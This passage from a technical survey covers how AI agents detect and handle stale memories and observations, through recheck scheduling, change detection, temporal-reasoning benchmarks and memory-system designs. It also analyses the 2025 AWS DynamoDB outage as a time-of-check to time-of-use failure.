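The formula counts only the value of learning whether the old fact still holds, but a recheck often reveals the new fact as well. If the new fact is equally useful, this adds qg to the value of a recheck, making it worth the full 20 for any belief at least 18 hours old. The advice to drop very old beliefs without checking therefore applies only when a check is unlikely to reveal a usable replacement.

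Rechecking can also do harm. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent outdated observations during household tasks in a text simulation, then continued each run twice from the same point, once with a fresh look at the surroundings and once without. The fresh look can rescue a failing run, but the extra step can also derail one that would have succeeded. The researchers used these pairs to train a policy that takes the fresh look only when it predicts that the benefit outweighs the risk. With the model Qwen3-14B, the policy raised the success rate from 70.33 to 73.33 percent, a gain of nine episodes out of 300, and never interrupted a run in which the observation was correct.

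### Dividing checks among many facts

An agent usually holds more beliefs than it can recheck. Engineers who work on communication networks and search engines have studied this problem for decades.

Network engineers usually try to minimise the age of information. According to Yates, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Age of Information*, work on real-time databases was perhaps the first to use such a measure, and studies of safety messages between cars later led to a general theory. Between updates, age grows by one second per second. When an update arrives, age falls to the time that the update spent on its way. If Y is the time between updates and each takes a fixed time T to arrive, the average age is

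T + E[Y²] / (2 · E[Y])

where E stands for the average. The shop's monitoring program writes its status page every ten minutes and the page is available at once, so the average age is five minutes. If the program ran at random times that were ten minutes apart on average, the average age would be ten minutes, because the page spends more of its time in the long gaps.

Sending updates less often can give the receiver fresher information. Yates and colleagues explain that a source that sends updates as fast as possible can fill the network's queue, so that each update is already old when it arrives. An agent that floods a struggling server with status requests may delay its own answers in the same way.

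Age alone does not show which belief to check first, because a day matters more for a share price than for a street address. Cho and Garcia-Molina studied how a search engine should divide a limited number of visits among pages with different change rates. If the engine visits a page at regular intervals I, its copy is up to date for an average share of the time equal to

(1 − e^(−λI)) / (λI)

Averaging the survival formula over the interval between refreshes gives the fraction of time that a search engine's copy of a page is up to date. If the engine refreshes the copy as often as the page changes, the copy is up to date only 63 percent of the time. To reach 80 percent, the engine must refresh it about twice as often as the page changes.

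Cho and Garcia-Molina proved that visiting all pages equally often is better than visiting each page in proportion to its change rate, whatever the mix of change rates. The table applies their formula to one of their examples, in which five pages change between one and five times a day and the engine can make five visits a day in total.

| Schedule | Visits to the page with 1 change | 2 changes | 3 changes | 4 changes | 5 changes | Average share up to date |
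|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 31.7% |
| Equal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 36.5% |
| Best possible | 1.15 | 1.36 | 1.35 | 1.14 | 0.00 | 37.4% |

The best schedule never visits the page that changes most, because the engine's copy would soon be out of date again. Cho and Garcia-Molina give a simpler example in which one page changes nine times a day, another changes once a day, and the engine can make only one visit. They estimate that visiting the slower page gains a quarter of a day of freshness, compared with a thirty-sixth of a day for the faster one.

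The best schedule depends on the goal. If the goal is instead to minimise how long the engine's copies have been out of date, the best number of visits for the five pages rises slightly with the change rate, from 0.84 to 1.09. *Proportional vs. Uniform* (Pandey, 2003) shows that proportional visits always do better than equal ones if the aim is to gain as much information as possible from updates, as it might be for a news archive. Later crawlers can also respond to hints that a page has changed, and *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) gives a way to schedule visits using such hints even when they are unreliable.

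An agent should read fast-changing facts when it needs them instead of storing them in memory, although they can still change between when it reads them and when it acts.

### ERRAND

A search engine can treat keeping its copies fresh as a goal in itself, but an agent that rechecks a belief uses an action it could have used on its task, and the fresh belief is useful only if a later task depends on it. ERRAND therefore compares the value of each recheck with the value of continuing the task.

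The system first collects free evidence. Whenever a task takes the agent to a place that one of its beliefs describes, ERRAND compares what the agent sees with what it has stored. Beliefs that the agent uses often stay up to date in this way, so the budget can go to the others. Between observations, ERRAND updates the chance that each belief is stale with the two-state formula. It then puts a value on each possible recheck by multiplying

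- min(qℓ, (1 − q)g),
- how often the agent uses the belief,
- how long the answer is likely to stay useful, or the time left in the run if that is shorter, and
- a discount between 0 and 1 that depends on the location.

ERRAND divides this value by the number of actions the recheck would take and compares the result with a threshold. The threshold rises while the agent is using its whole budget and falls when there is budget to spare, but never below a fixed floor. If no recheck meets the threshold, the agent carries on with its task. ERRAND also favors the adequate check that takes the fewest actions, which may mean waiting until a task takes the agent past the place anyway, or reading something nearby that changes along with the fact.

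If a belief turns out to be false, ERRAND stores the new value but keeps the old one in case it becomes true again. It withholds beliefs that are too doubtful to use, but still compares them with what the agent sees, so a chance observation can restore them.

Wu and colleagues tested ERRAND in a scripted world of places, paths and characters. The agent ran on Qwen3-8B, a small language model, and received orders to go somewhere or to fetch and deliver an object. It began with 26 stored facts, all true, such as which paths were open and what kind of fuse a product needed. The facts then changed without notice. At every step, each fact in the fastest-changing group had a 0.6 percent chance of changing and, once changed, a 2 percent chance of changing back, so in the long run the stored version was false 23 percent of the time. Each run lasted 2,000 steps, and rechecking a fact took one action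 plus one for each unit of distance to the relevant place.

Without rechecks, the agent succeeded in 85.8 percent of the steps that relied on a stored fact that still held, and in 6.3 percent of those that relied on a fact that had changed. The next table compares ways to use a limited number of recheck actions per 100 steps. Eager rechecking checks the most doubtful belief whenever the limit allows, and the perfect filter hides every false belief without using any actions.

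| Policy | Success, limit of 6 | Limit of 12 | Limit of 24 | Uses of stale facts, limit of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rechecks | 51.1% | 51.1% | 51.1% | 43.2% |
| Perfect filter | 53.8% | 53.8% | 53.8% | 3.4% |
| Random rechecks | 55.1% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 18.6% |
| Fixed schedule | 58.1% | 61.4% | 64.9% | 17.1% |
| Eager rechecking | 57.8% | 61.9% | 66.2% | 21.9% |
| ERRAND | 65.8% | 71.9% | 71.5% | 12.2% |

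The perfect filter nearly eliminated the use of stale facts but barely improved success, because the agent still lacked the new facts. With no limit, ERRAND succeeded more often than eager rechecking (71.4 versus 67.4 percent) while using a much smaller share of its steps for rechecks (11.0 versus 70.7 percent).

A check can come too early, as happened with one product's fuse requirement. Eager rechecking last confirmed the requirement at step 503, the requirement changed at step 641, and at step 720 the agent delivered an object with the wrong fuse. In the matching run, ERRAND delayed the recheck. At step 690 the agent went to the same place to recheck something else, saw the new requirement without making a separate trip, and delivered successfully at step 722.

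Most of the advantage came from choosing better rechecks. When Wu and colleagues made different policies use the same share of steps for rechecking, better estimates of uncertainty added 2.6 percentage points, and weighing whether each recheck was worthwhile added another 10.3. The first gain could be due to chance in the three matched runs, but the second was clear. In a separate test, ERRAND lost 5.0 points when it treated every change as permanent.

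ERRAND's lead was also much smaller when counting only the steps in which the agent used a stored fact. On these steps, it beat eager rechecking by only 1.8 points at the middle limit, a difference that could be due to chance. Wu and colleagues explain that their main measure also credits a policy for stale facts that the agent avoided using. With a less capable model half the size, ERRAND's overall lead at this limit fell from 10.0 to 2.1 points.

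Wu and colleagues showed the danger of misjudging the rate of change in a second simulated world, made up of software tools, where they varied that rate tenfold. A policy that timed its rechecks by published estimates of how long such facts last fell from 68.3 percent success to 46.7 percent at the highest rate, where eager rechecking achieved 62.5 percent. ERRAND fell only from 69.7 to 67.5 percent, and a version given the true rate scored about two or three points higher throughout.

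These worlds suited ERRAND because their facts changed at random between two values, as its formula assumes. In a test where facts changed together, rechecking still helped more than the formula predicted, by 1.9 points on average. Changes that come in bursts or follow a daily rhythm would be a harder test.

### Surprising outcomes

An unexpected failure, like age, is a reason to doubt a belief. Suppose an action based on a belief fails 5 percent of the time when the belief is true and 25 percent of the time when it is stale. A failure is five times as likely if the belief is stale, so it multiplies the odds of staleness by five. If the belief had a 5 percent chance of being stale, one failure raises that chance to 21 percent. Given the figures in the earlier example, the agent should then check the belief before using it again.

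The agent gets this evidence only for beliefs it uses, and collecting it involves some failures. The calculation also needs a starting probability, which again depends on the change rate. A change detector doesn't need a starting probability. It adds up the evidence from outcomes until the total reaches a threshold. The best known is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954.

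Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, describe how it works. Let f₀(x) be the probability of an outcome x before the change and f₁(x) its probability afterwards. The detector starts at W₀ = 0 and after each outcome computes

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ln(f₁(xₙ) / f₀(xₙ)))

The detector keeps a running score, W. Outcomes that are more likely after the change than before it raise W, and other outcomes lower it. The detector raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b. W cannot fall below zero, so a long run of successes does not make the detector slower to react to later failures.

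For failure rates of 5 and 25 percent, a failure adds ln(0.25/0.05), or 1.61, and a success subtracts 0.24, so about seven successes offset one failure. With these weights scaled and rounded to +7 and −1 and a threshold of 20, eight uses of a belief might go as follows.

| Use | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Success | Failure | Success | Success | Failure | Failure | Success | Failure |
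| W | 0 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 12 | 19 | 18 | 25 (alarm) |

A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but delays detection of a real change. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated measurement whose average shifts from 0 to 0.1 at the 500th reading, while single readings typically vary by about 1. With a threshold of 2, the alarm came 60 readings after the shift. A threshold of 1 would have been quicker but would have raised a false alarm at the 112th reading.

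*Beyond boundaries* (2024) credits Gary Lorden with the first theory of this trade-off for the worst case. In 1971 he fixed the average time to a false alarm and looked for the detector with the shortest worst-case delay. He showed that CUSUM comes close to the optimum when false alarms are rare. If A is the average number of uses before a false alarm, the delay is then approximately

ln(A) / D, where D is the average rise in W per outcome after the change, before the floor at zero applies

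In the example, D is 0.25 · 1.61 − 0.75 · 0.24, or about 0.22. Doubling the time between false alarms therefore adds only about three uses to the delay. A change that is harder to detect has a smaller D and a longer delay. This detection delay is only the first part of the oversight delay for a person supervising the agent.

### Alarms for reused reasoning

Many agents save the result of a long chain of reasoning and reuse it when the same kind of question comes up again. This saves time, but when the underlying facts change, the agent keeps giving the old answer. *Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, October 2026) applied change detection to these saved results.

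Existing systems often count successes and failures. In ExpeL, a new lesson starts with a score of 2, gains or loses a point with each vote, and is removed at zero. ACE counts helpful and harmful uses separately and flags a lesson once the harmful uses equal or outnumber the helpful ones. Zhou and colleagues show that giving both outcomes equal weight tests for the wrong change. If a memory normally fails 5 percent of the time, an equal-weight counter with a cap on trust is the best detector for a jump to 95 percent. But a changed fact may affect only some of the questions that a memory answers. If the failure rate rises to 25 percent, successes still outnumber failures, so trust in the memory keeps increasing.

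A detector with weights of +7 and −1 catches this change within 41 uses and raises a false alarm about once in 160,000 uses. An equal-weight counter takes 5.7 times as long. If trust has no cap, all the trust a memory built up while it was correct can also count in its favor after it goes stale. At a failure rate of 25 percent, the chance that the memory is never retired is at least 50 percent under ACE's rule and at least 89 percent under ExpeL's.

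Zhou and colleagues tested these rules on questions that take two to four steps of reasoning over a database, such as following a chain of relations from one person to another. They edited the facts during long streams of questions and checked a random 10 percent of the answers against the current database. To compare the detectors alone, they applied each rule to the same 156 stale memories. By the end of the stream, the two counters had left 50 and 47 percent of them in use, while the CUSUM detector had left 2 percent. With delays capped at 10,000 uses, the average detection delay was about 4,000 uses for the counters and 67 for CUSUM.

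In their full system, the agent must also check a new memory's answers against fresh reasoning before it may rely on that memory. One memory needed 33 checked answers, or about 330 uses at a checking rate of 10 percent. Suppose the facts behind a question change once a month on average. If the question comes up 100 times a day, the checks take 3.3 days, and by the survival formula the agent can use a trusted memory for at most about 90 percent of the questions. If it comes up five times a day, the checks take 66 days and the share falls to 11 percent, because the facts usually change first.

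With five open models of up to 8 billion parameters, the counters gave 7 to 13.5 times as many stale answers as the full system, even when the full system received no notice of edits. The difference in overall accuracy was smaller. Qwen3-8B answered 38 percent of the questions correctly by reasoning afresh, about 62 percent with the counters, and 65 percent with the full system, which received notice of every edit in this comparison.

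Such notices are the most direct evidence that a belief no longer holds, and an agent that receives all of them hardly needs a detector. When notices covered only some of the edits, the detector caught most of the edits without notices (see the table of stale answers per 10,000 questions).

| Edits announced | Discarding memories only after a notice | Adding the CUSUM detector |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 125 | 13 |
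| 50% | 325 | 28 |
| None | 810 | 66 |

The tests supplied an exact answer for every check, which many agents don't have, and the counters were simplified versions of the original systems. The edits were also large, whereas when Zhou and colleagues used real changes to Wikidata, a public database, only about 3 percent of the answers behind a memory changed in a typical year. The counters again gave more stale answers, but their overall accuracy was 3.5 points higher than the new system's, because using a slightly outdated memory still led to fewer mistakes than reasoning afresh.

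## Whether agents notice that observations and memories have expired

If an agent has no formula for when to recheck an earlier result, its language model has to decide whether the result is still good enough to use, based on whatever information about time is in its context.

### Calling a tool again

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested this judgement with TicToc, a dataset of 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios. In each conversation, the agent has already used a tool, and the user's last message asks for something that the earlier result would settle if it still held. The agent can answer directly or call the tool again.

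Each conversation has three versions that differ only in how much time passes before the last message. The gaps depend on how quickly the subject changes, and the table shows their averages.

| Subject changes | Example | Short gap | Medium gap | Long gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly | Airline baggage rules | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| Moderately | Hotel room availability | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
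| Quickly | Stock market orders | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

At least five people judged each of the resulting 5,592 cases, choosing a direct answer or a new call, or leaning towards one of them. Cheng and colleagues kept the 3,016 cases on which the judges clearly agreed. They then gave each model a balanced score:

score = ½ · (share of wanted calls that the model made + share of unwanted calls that it avoided)

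A model that always calls the tool scores 50 percent, and so does one that never calls it or chooses at random.

The researchers tested 18 models, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and open models from the Qwen, Llama and Ministral families. The best model scored just above 55 percent without timestamps. No model passed 65 percent with a timestamp on every message, even though the dataset leaves out the cases that people found hard. Stating the elapsed time outright ("2 minutes passed") added at most 4 points, and nothing for most models, which suggests that arithmetic was not the main obstacle.

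With timestamps, most models called tools more often, whether or not people wanted a call. The number of calls also rose with the length of the conversation, even among conversations with similar gaps of about three minutes or about three days. Cheng and colleagues therefore suggest that models use the number of turns to judge how much time has passed. Turn count is a poor measure of time, since ten short messages can take two minutes and a single message can follow a three-month break.

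The written reasoning of six Qwen3 models is consistent with this. Only 1 to 3 percent of the texts contained a timestamp, and 9 to 16 percent contained any word about time. The smaller models also sometimes acted against their own reasoning. In a quarter of all cases, Qwen3-1.7B decided to answer directly but then called the tool anyway. These cases made up 61 percent of its unwanted calls. In models with 8 billion parameters or more, this happened in about 2 percent of cases.

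A sentence in the prompt warning that the environment may change had almost no effect. Example rules about when to call a tool again helped o3 and o4-mini considerably, but did little for most other models. Preference training worked much better. Cheng and colleagues trained five open models of up to 8 billion parameters to assign a higher probability to the response people preferred than to the alternative, with a wider margin where people agreed more. All five improved greatly on 26 scenarios left out of training, so the skill carries over to new subjects, at least within conversations of the same format.

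The score measures agreement with the preferences of human judges, who didn't bear the consequences of unnecessary calls or wrong answers. An agent that weighs those consequences may have good reason to disagree with the judges.

### Knowing the date and not using it

Newer models often look up the time and then fail to use it. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a test in which a user has booked a health check for 6 May. The agent's notes contain the booking, preparation instructions, and the user's plan to rest tonight and continue preparing tomorrow. On 5 June the user returns and asks how to spend the evening, and the agent can call a clock to check the date. A good answer doesn't help the user prepare for the appointment, which has passed, or assume that they attended, because the notes don't record whether they did.

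Four of the five models tested produce visible reasoning, and these four called the clock in 105 of 112 cases after the appointment date. Su and colleagues examined 346 responses in which these models had the current date, either from the clock or from the prompt. In 342 of them, the reasoning stated that the appointment had passed. In 116 of those 342, the answer still treated the appointment as upcoming.

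The error rate varied widely across models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made this error in 58 of 87 responses and Qwen3.5-397B in 53 of 88, but hy3 made it in only 5 of 87 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in none of 84. The error is evidently not inherent in language models, but a model that can read a clock may still make it.

Putting today's date in the user's request reduced the number of answers that treated the appointment as upcoming from 71 to 28 in 118 matched pairs. A note from the harness that gave both dates and stated whether the appointment had passed reduced the number from 73 to 0 in 123 pairs. But 54 percent of the answers with this note used words associated with a completed appointment. The count relied on keywords, so some of these answers were probably hedged, but others assumed without evidence that the appointment had taken place.

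The set-up may exaggerate the problem because the saved plan contains the words "tonight" and "tomorrow", which a model can easily read as relative to the day of the new question. But real notes contain such words too, and a harness can replace them with dates when it saves the note.

A harness can also compare the dates itself. In *ChronoState*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to choose actions such as refreshing an expired copy of data. When the prompt included the elapsed time, the model chose correctly 98.9 percent of the time, but the researchers still recommend ordinary code for simple expiry checks. Either way, the elapsed time should come from a clock, because models are poor at estimating even how long their own tasks take, according to *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026).

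### Files that change after the agent has read them

Knowing the time doesn't tell an agent that somebody has edited a file. In *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) gave agents 40 questions to answer from a folder of documents. They first altered a fact in the documents, such as a name or a date, let the agent read the altered text, and then restored the original. The folder then contained the correct answer, but the agent's context still contained the altered version. The table shows how many of the 40 questions each model answered correctly with different kinds of help.

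| Help | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| A notice that the file has changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| A list of the changes, which the agent must read before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Concord | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The notice named the changed file, so the agent only had to reopen it, but it often answered from the old text instead. Concord, the system that Liu and colleagues propose, records which file each passage in the context came from, so it doesn't rely on the model to stop using old text. When a file changes, Concord corrects the passage if the edit is small. Otherwise it removes the passage and tells the agent to read the file again. Concord used 46 percent fewer tokens than the list of changes.

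Concord's perfect score depends on detecting every change. In the test, all edits went through a single tool that Concord monitored. It would have to rely on notifications or periodic checks for a database that other companies can edit, and the context could be stale between them.

### Noticing a change and acting on it

New information can also undermine an old memory without mentioning it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says they cycle to work every day and months later says they broke a leg playing basketball. The second message does not mention cycling, but an assistant planning the user's commute should take the injury into account.

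Their benchmark has 400 such scenarios, each hidden in a conversation history of up to 150,000 tokens. In some, both messages concern the same fact, as when a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In others, a change in one fact undermines a different one, as the injury does. Three questions per scenario, 1,200 in all, test separate abilities:

- recognising the change, when asked directly whether the user still cycles to work
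- rejecting a false premise, when asked for a bike maintenance plan because the user rides every day
- adapting to the change, when asked to suggest a commute for this week

The table gives the percentage of acceptable answers, averaged over both kinds of scenario. LightMem and CUPMem are memory systems, and both ran on GPT-4o-mini.

| System | Recognising | Rejecting | Adapting | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
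| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5 | 22.0 | 63.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0 | 3.8 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| LightMem | 37.0 | 0.8 | 15.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMem | 90.0 | 76.5 | 37.5 | 68.0 |

For most of these systems, recognising a change was easier than adapting to it. A direct question mentions the doubtful belief, so the model only has to look for later evidence against it. A request for a commute plan mentions neither the cycling nor the injury, so the model has to work out which memories matter, recognise that one undermines another, and change its advice. A request with a false premise is harder still, because the premise steers both the search and the answer towards the old memory, and going along with the user looks helpful.

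LightMem retrieved the new evidence for 77.5 percent of the questions with a false premise, but even when it did, its answer was wrong 99 percent of the time. Chao and colleagues traced part of the problem to the step where LightMem saves a new memory. In 60.5 percent of cases, the old memory was among the first three that LightMem compared with the new one, but it classified only 3.3 percent of these old memories as needing an update. Without an update, both versions stayed in the store with equal standing.

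Chao and colleagues built CUPMem, which settles such conflicts when new information arrives. It looks for memories that the information might affect, including those about other parts of the user's life, and decides whether to keep each one, mark it as stale, replace it, or record that the present state is unknown. Later answers may rely only on memories that are still active. This raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7 to 68 percent. On adapting, however, CUPMem remained well below Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no memory system. Adapting requires more than knowing the user's current state, since the agent must also use it well, for example to plan a good commute for a user who can't cycle.

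Some of the expected conclusions are debatable. In one of the paper's examples, a user who lived in Portland mentions a bark scorpion in their boot and relentless dry heat, and the assistant is expected to infer that they have moved. A Portland resident on holiday in the desert could write the same message. The scores therefore partly measure how readily a system draws such inferences, when asking the user would sometimes be wiser.

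### Old and new versions side by side

Even when every change is explicit, a memory system that keeps all versions of a fact has to select which one to return. Most memory systems search by similarity. They convert each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and return the texts closest to the question. Suppose an agent stores that the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for Bora-Hansgrohe and later stores that he rides for TotalEnergies. Both statements match the question "Which team does Sagan ride for now?" about equally well.

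*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured how often similarity search returns outdated facts, using 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as people's teams, employers and political parties. On the 468 facts set aside for testing, the search ranked an outdated version first for 53 percent of the questions. Moving the more recent of the two closest matches to the top raised the share of current first results from 46.4 to 92.5 percent.

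After this re-ranking, the top five results still contained both a current and an outdated version for 97 percent of the questions, and a language model had to answer from all five. The table shows how often Qwen2.5 14B and GLM-4.6 answered correctly with and without a year beside each statement.

| Search method | Current version first | Qwen, no years | GLM, no years | Qwen, with years | GLM, with years |
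|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 46.4% | 55.8% | 61.1% | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| Similarity, re-ranked by date | 92.5% | 32.9% | 67.7% | 95.7% | 94.4% |
| Name matching, old versions kept | 98.9% | 32.7% | 68.4% | 98.3% | 95.7% |
| Name matching, old versions overwritten | 98.9% | 98.3% | 97.9% | 98.3% | 97.2% |

Re-ranking doubled how often the first result was current but made Qwen's answers worse. The last two methods return the same first result for every question, so the 65.6-point gap in Qwen's accuracy must come from the results below it. When Murshed reversed the order of the re-ranked results, Qwen's answers were better than with plain similarity search, which suggests that this model tends to use whichever version comes last.

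Nearly all the differences disappear when the statements have years beside them. Showing the date of each memory is therefore the easiest remedy, if the dates are right and the memory system returns them. Murshed tested two releases of Mem0, a popular memory system, and neither returns the dates.

Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, isolated the harm done by a single outdated statement. They gave Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replace lower ones. Both models answered all 74 questions correctly when the statements were the latest version of a fact and three unrelated ones. When the researchers swapped one unrelated statement for the old version of the fact, accuracy fell to 44.6 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8 percent for Qwen3-14B. All 50 errors repeated the old value.

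Age may not be the only reason, because the updates in this test are invented and the old values often match what a model learned in training. For example, one fact first gives the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* as Pierre Beaumarchais, which is true, and the update changes it to Thomas Kyd. An agent's real memories more often concern things that were not in its model's training data, so training would favour the old values less.

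### Overwriting and invalidating

A memory system can keep old versions out of the context by overwriting or invalidating them. Overwriting deletes the old statement when a new one arrives. In Murshed's test, this cut the store from 995 statements to 467 and left no old versions to confuse the model. But the agent can no longer say which team Sagan used to ride for, and it cannot recover the old statement if the new one is wrong.

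Invalidating keeps the old statement and marks it as no longer valid. This preserves the history, but it only helps if the search uses the marks. Graphiti, a memory system that works this way, correctly marked 157 of 179 outdated facts. Its default search doesn't use the marks, so the current version came first for only 35 percent of questions. When Murshed gave unmarked facts priority in the search, the figure rose to 83 percent.

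Both methods require the system to recognise that two statements concern the same fact. This is easy if each statement gives the full name, but people usually give it once and then use a shorter form. A memory system has to work out that "Ebrard now occupies the office" updates an earlier statement about Marcelo Ebrard, not a relative. The table shows how often the current version came first when later statements used full names and when they used short ones.

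| How the system recognises the same fact | Full names | Short names |
|---|---|---|
| Exact name in a list of known names | 97.2% | 16.9% |
| Similarity above a threshold | 85.9% | 51.3% |
| Closest spelling in the list | 96.8% | 71.4% |
| Closest spelling, for the question as well | 98.9% | 83.1% |
| Perfect recognition of stored facts | 97.9% | 82.7% |

Even with perfect recognition of stored facts, performance falls to 82.7 percent, because the search still has to match a full name in the question with a short name in the store. Matching names in the question as well partly solves this problem and needs no extra information.

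A language model that decides which stored facts to overwrite can delete unrelated ones. Murshed rebuilt ERASE, a published method that retrieves the five stored facts closest to each new statement and asks a model to keep, rewrite or delete them. With GLM-4.6 making these decisions, 98 percent of the final answers were correct. Qwen2.5 14B also deleted facts about people the new statement did not mention, and the search then returned no version of 13 percent of the facts. These whole-system tests used only 150 facts each.

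### Larger models and misleading dates

Larger models handle outdated notes better when the notes look old. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, tested four Qwen3 models on tasks such as booking a room. In one set of tasks, an outdated note was the only information about the right choice. In the other, the prompt also contained a current calendar entry, which was always correct. Hu and Ramachandran then made the old note more plausible in steps, for example by giving it a later date than the calendar entry. The table shows how often each model followed the note.

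| Information in the prompt | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old note only | 92% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Old note and current entry | 19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Most plausible old note and current entry | 63% | 72% | 93% | 100% |

The first row is unsurprising, since the models had no other information to use. In the last row, the larger models did worse than the smaller ones, which reverses the usual pattern. A further experiment varied four features of the note separately. A misleading date increased reliance on the note by 52 to 56 percentage points in the two larger models and by 15 to 26 points in the two smaller ones, while an official-sounding source added only 11 to 14 points at any size. The date had its effect even when the note appeared just one day newer than the calendar entry, and larger gaps added little. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters were also much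 more sensitive to the date than one with 1 billion.

The larger models read dates more accurately and preferred the newer of two notes, which is usually the better one, but here the date was false. The danger lies in how memory systems assign dates. If a system summarises a three-month-old note and dates the summary today, the information looks new although nobody has checked it again. Each memory should therefore carry the date when somebody last checked the fact, even if the system has since copied or reworded the memory.

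Labelling both items with their source and time raised accuracy from 37 to 90 percent in the 4-billion-parameter model and from 41 to 95 percent in the 8-billion-parameter one. With the same labels, the two smaller models reached only 79 and 72 percent. Removing the old note brought all four to at least 95 percent. None of these models is large by current standards, so the results don't show whether sensitivity to dates keeps increasing in larger models.

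### Withdrawing what followed from a false memory

An agent also stores conclusions drawn from its memories. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, the agent has to replace the address, and its notes about commuting and nearby restaurants may be useless too. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe a memory system that records which memories support others and which decisions used them. When new evidence contradicts a memory, the system marks that memory as superseded, marks the claims it supported as needing verification, and keeps the decisions that used those claims as history only. Memories that don't depend on the superseded one stay active, even if their wording is similar.

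Before each answer, the system also checks whether the question assumes a fact that the system has marked as superseded. If so, it adds the old and the current fact to the prompt.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on 100 cases with three questions each: one about the present, one about the past, and one with a false premise. It answered 99 percent correctly, compared with 90 percent for the best of five alternatives. Most of the improvement came from the premise check. Without it, errors on the 100 false-premise questions rose from 3 to 50. Following the links made less difference. Without that step, the system made 11 errors in 300 answers instead of 3, a difference that could be due to chance. Each case had only six memories, and the model received up to five entries with each question, so it could usually work out the consequences itself. An agent with thousands of memories would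 depend more on the links.

One of the alternatives, which overwrote outdated memories, correctly answered only 42 percent of the questions about the past, compared with 100 percent for the system that kept them. This supports marking outdated memories as invalid instead of overwriting them wherever a user may ask what used to be true.

The links are the weak point, because the benchmark supplied them. A working agent would have to record what each conclusion rests on at the time it draws the conclusion, or reconstruct the links later from the text. A missing link would leave a false conclusion active, and a spurious link would make the agent withdraw a conclusion that still holds.

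## When the world changes between looking and acting

An agent can have current information when it decides and still act on a false belief, because the world may change before the action takes effect. Such a change caused a long outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, on 19 and 20 October 2025. The system at fault was conventional automation, not a language model.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the software that maintains the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database service on which many other AWS services depend. A program called the Planner regularly writes a plan that lists the servers behind each endpoint, the name through which customers reach the service. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, apply these plans independently of one another. Before an Enactor starts on a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than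 the last one applied. It then works through the endpoints one by one. On 19 October, the following happened:

1. One Enactor checked its plan, found that it was newer, and began to apply it. It then met unusually long delays and had to retry several endpoints.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them to every endpoint.
3. The second Enactor started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
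4. At the same moment, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main endpoint for the region and replaced the newer plan with its own. Its check had been correct, but it was now out of date.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which had just become the active one. This removed every address from the endpoint's record and left the system in a state in which no Enactor could apply another plan.

Customers lost their connections at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers found the cause 50 minutes later and had restored the records by 2:25 a.m. Some customers had to wait up to 15 minutes more, until their computers' saved copies of the old record expired.

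An Enactor replaced each plan in a transaction, which either happens completely or not at all, but the check took place outside it. If the transaction had included the check, the late Enactor could not have overwritten the newer plan.

The repair set off a second failure in EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual computers. A management program holds a lease on each physical server, and the lease lapses unless the program renews it every few minutes. Renewal depends on DynamoDB, so leases lapsed throughout the outage, and AWS could not start new virtual computers on servers without a lease. At 2:25 the program began to re-establish leases across the whole fleet. There were so many that each attempt timed out before it finished, and every failed attempt added more work to the queue.

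Suppose such a program handles 100 requests per second in order of arrival, and each request expires after five minutes. Once the queue holds more than 30,000 requests, each new request expires before it reaches the front, and its retry joins the back. The program then works at full speed without renewing anything. Starting at 4:14, AWS engineers broke this cycle by limiting new work and restarting some of the machines, which emptied their queues. All leases were restored by 5:28.

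### Time of check to time of use

The Enactor's fault is what security researchers call a time-of-check to time-of-use bug, in which a program checks a condition and later acts as though it still holds. In the textbook case, a program checks whether a user may open a file and then opens it by name, but by then the name may refer to a different file. Language-model agents leave longer gaps than ordinary programs because the model reasons between the check and the action.

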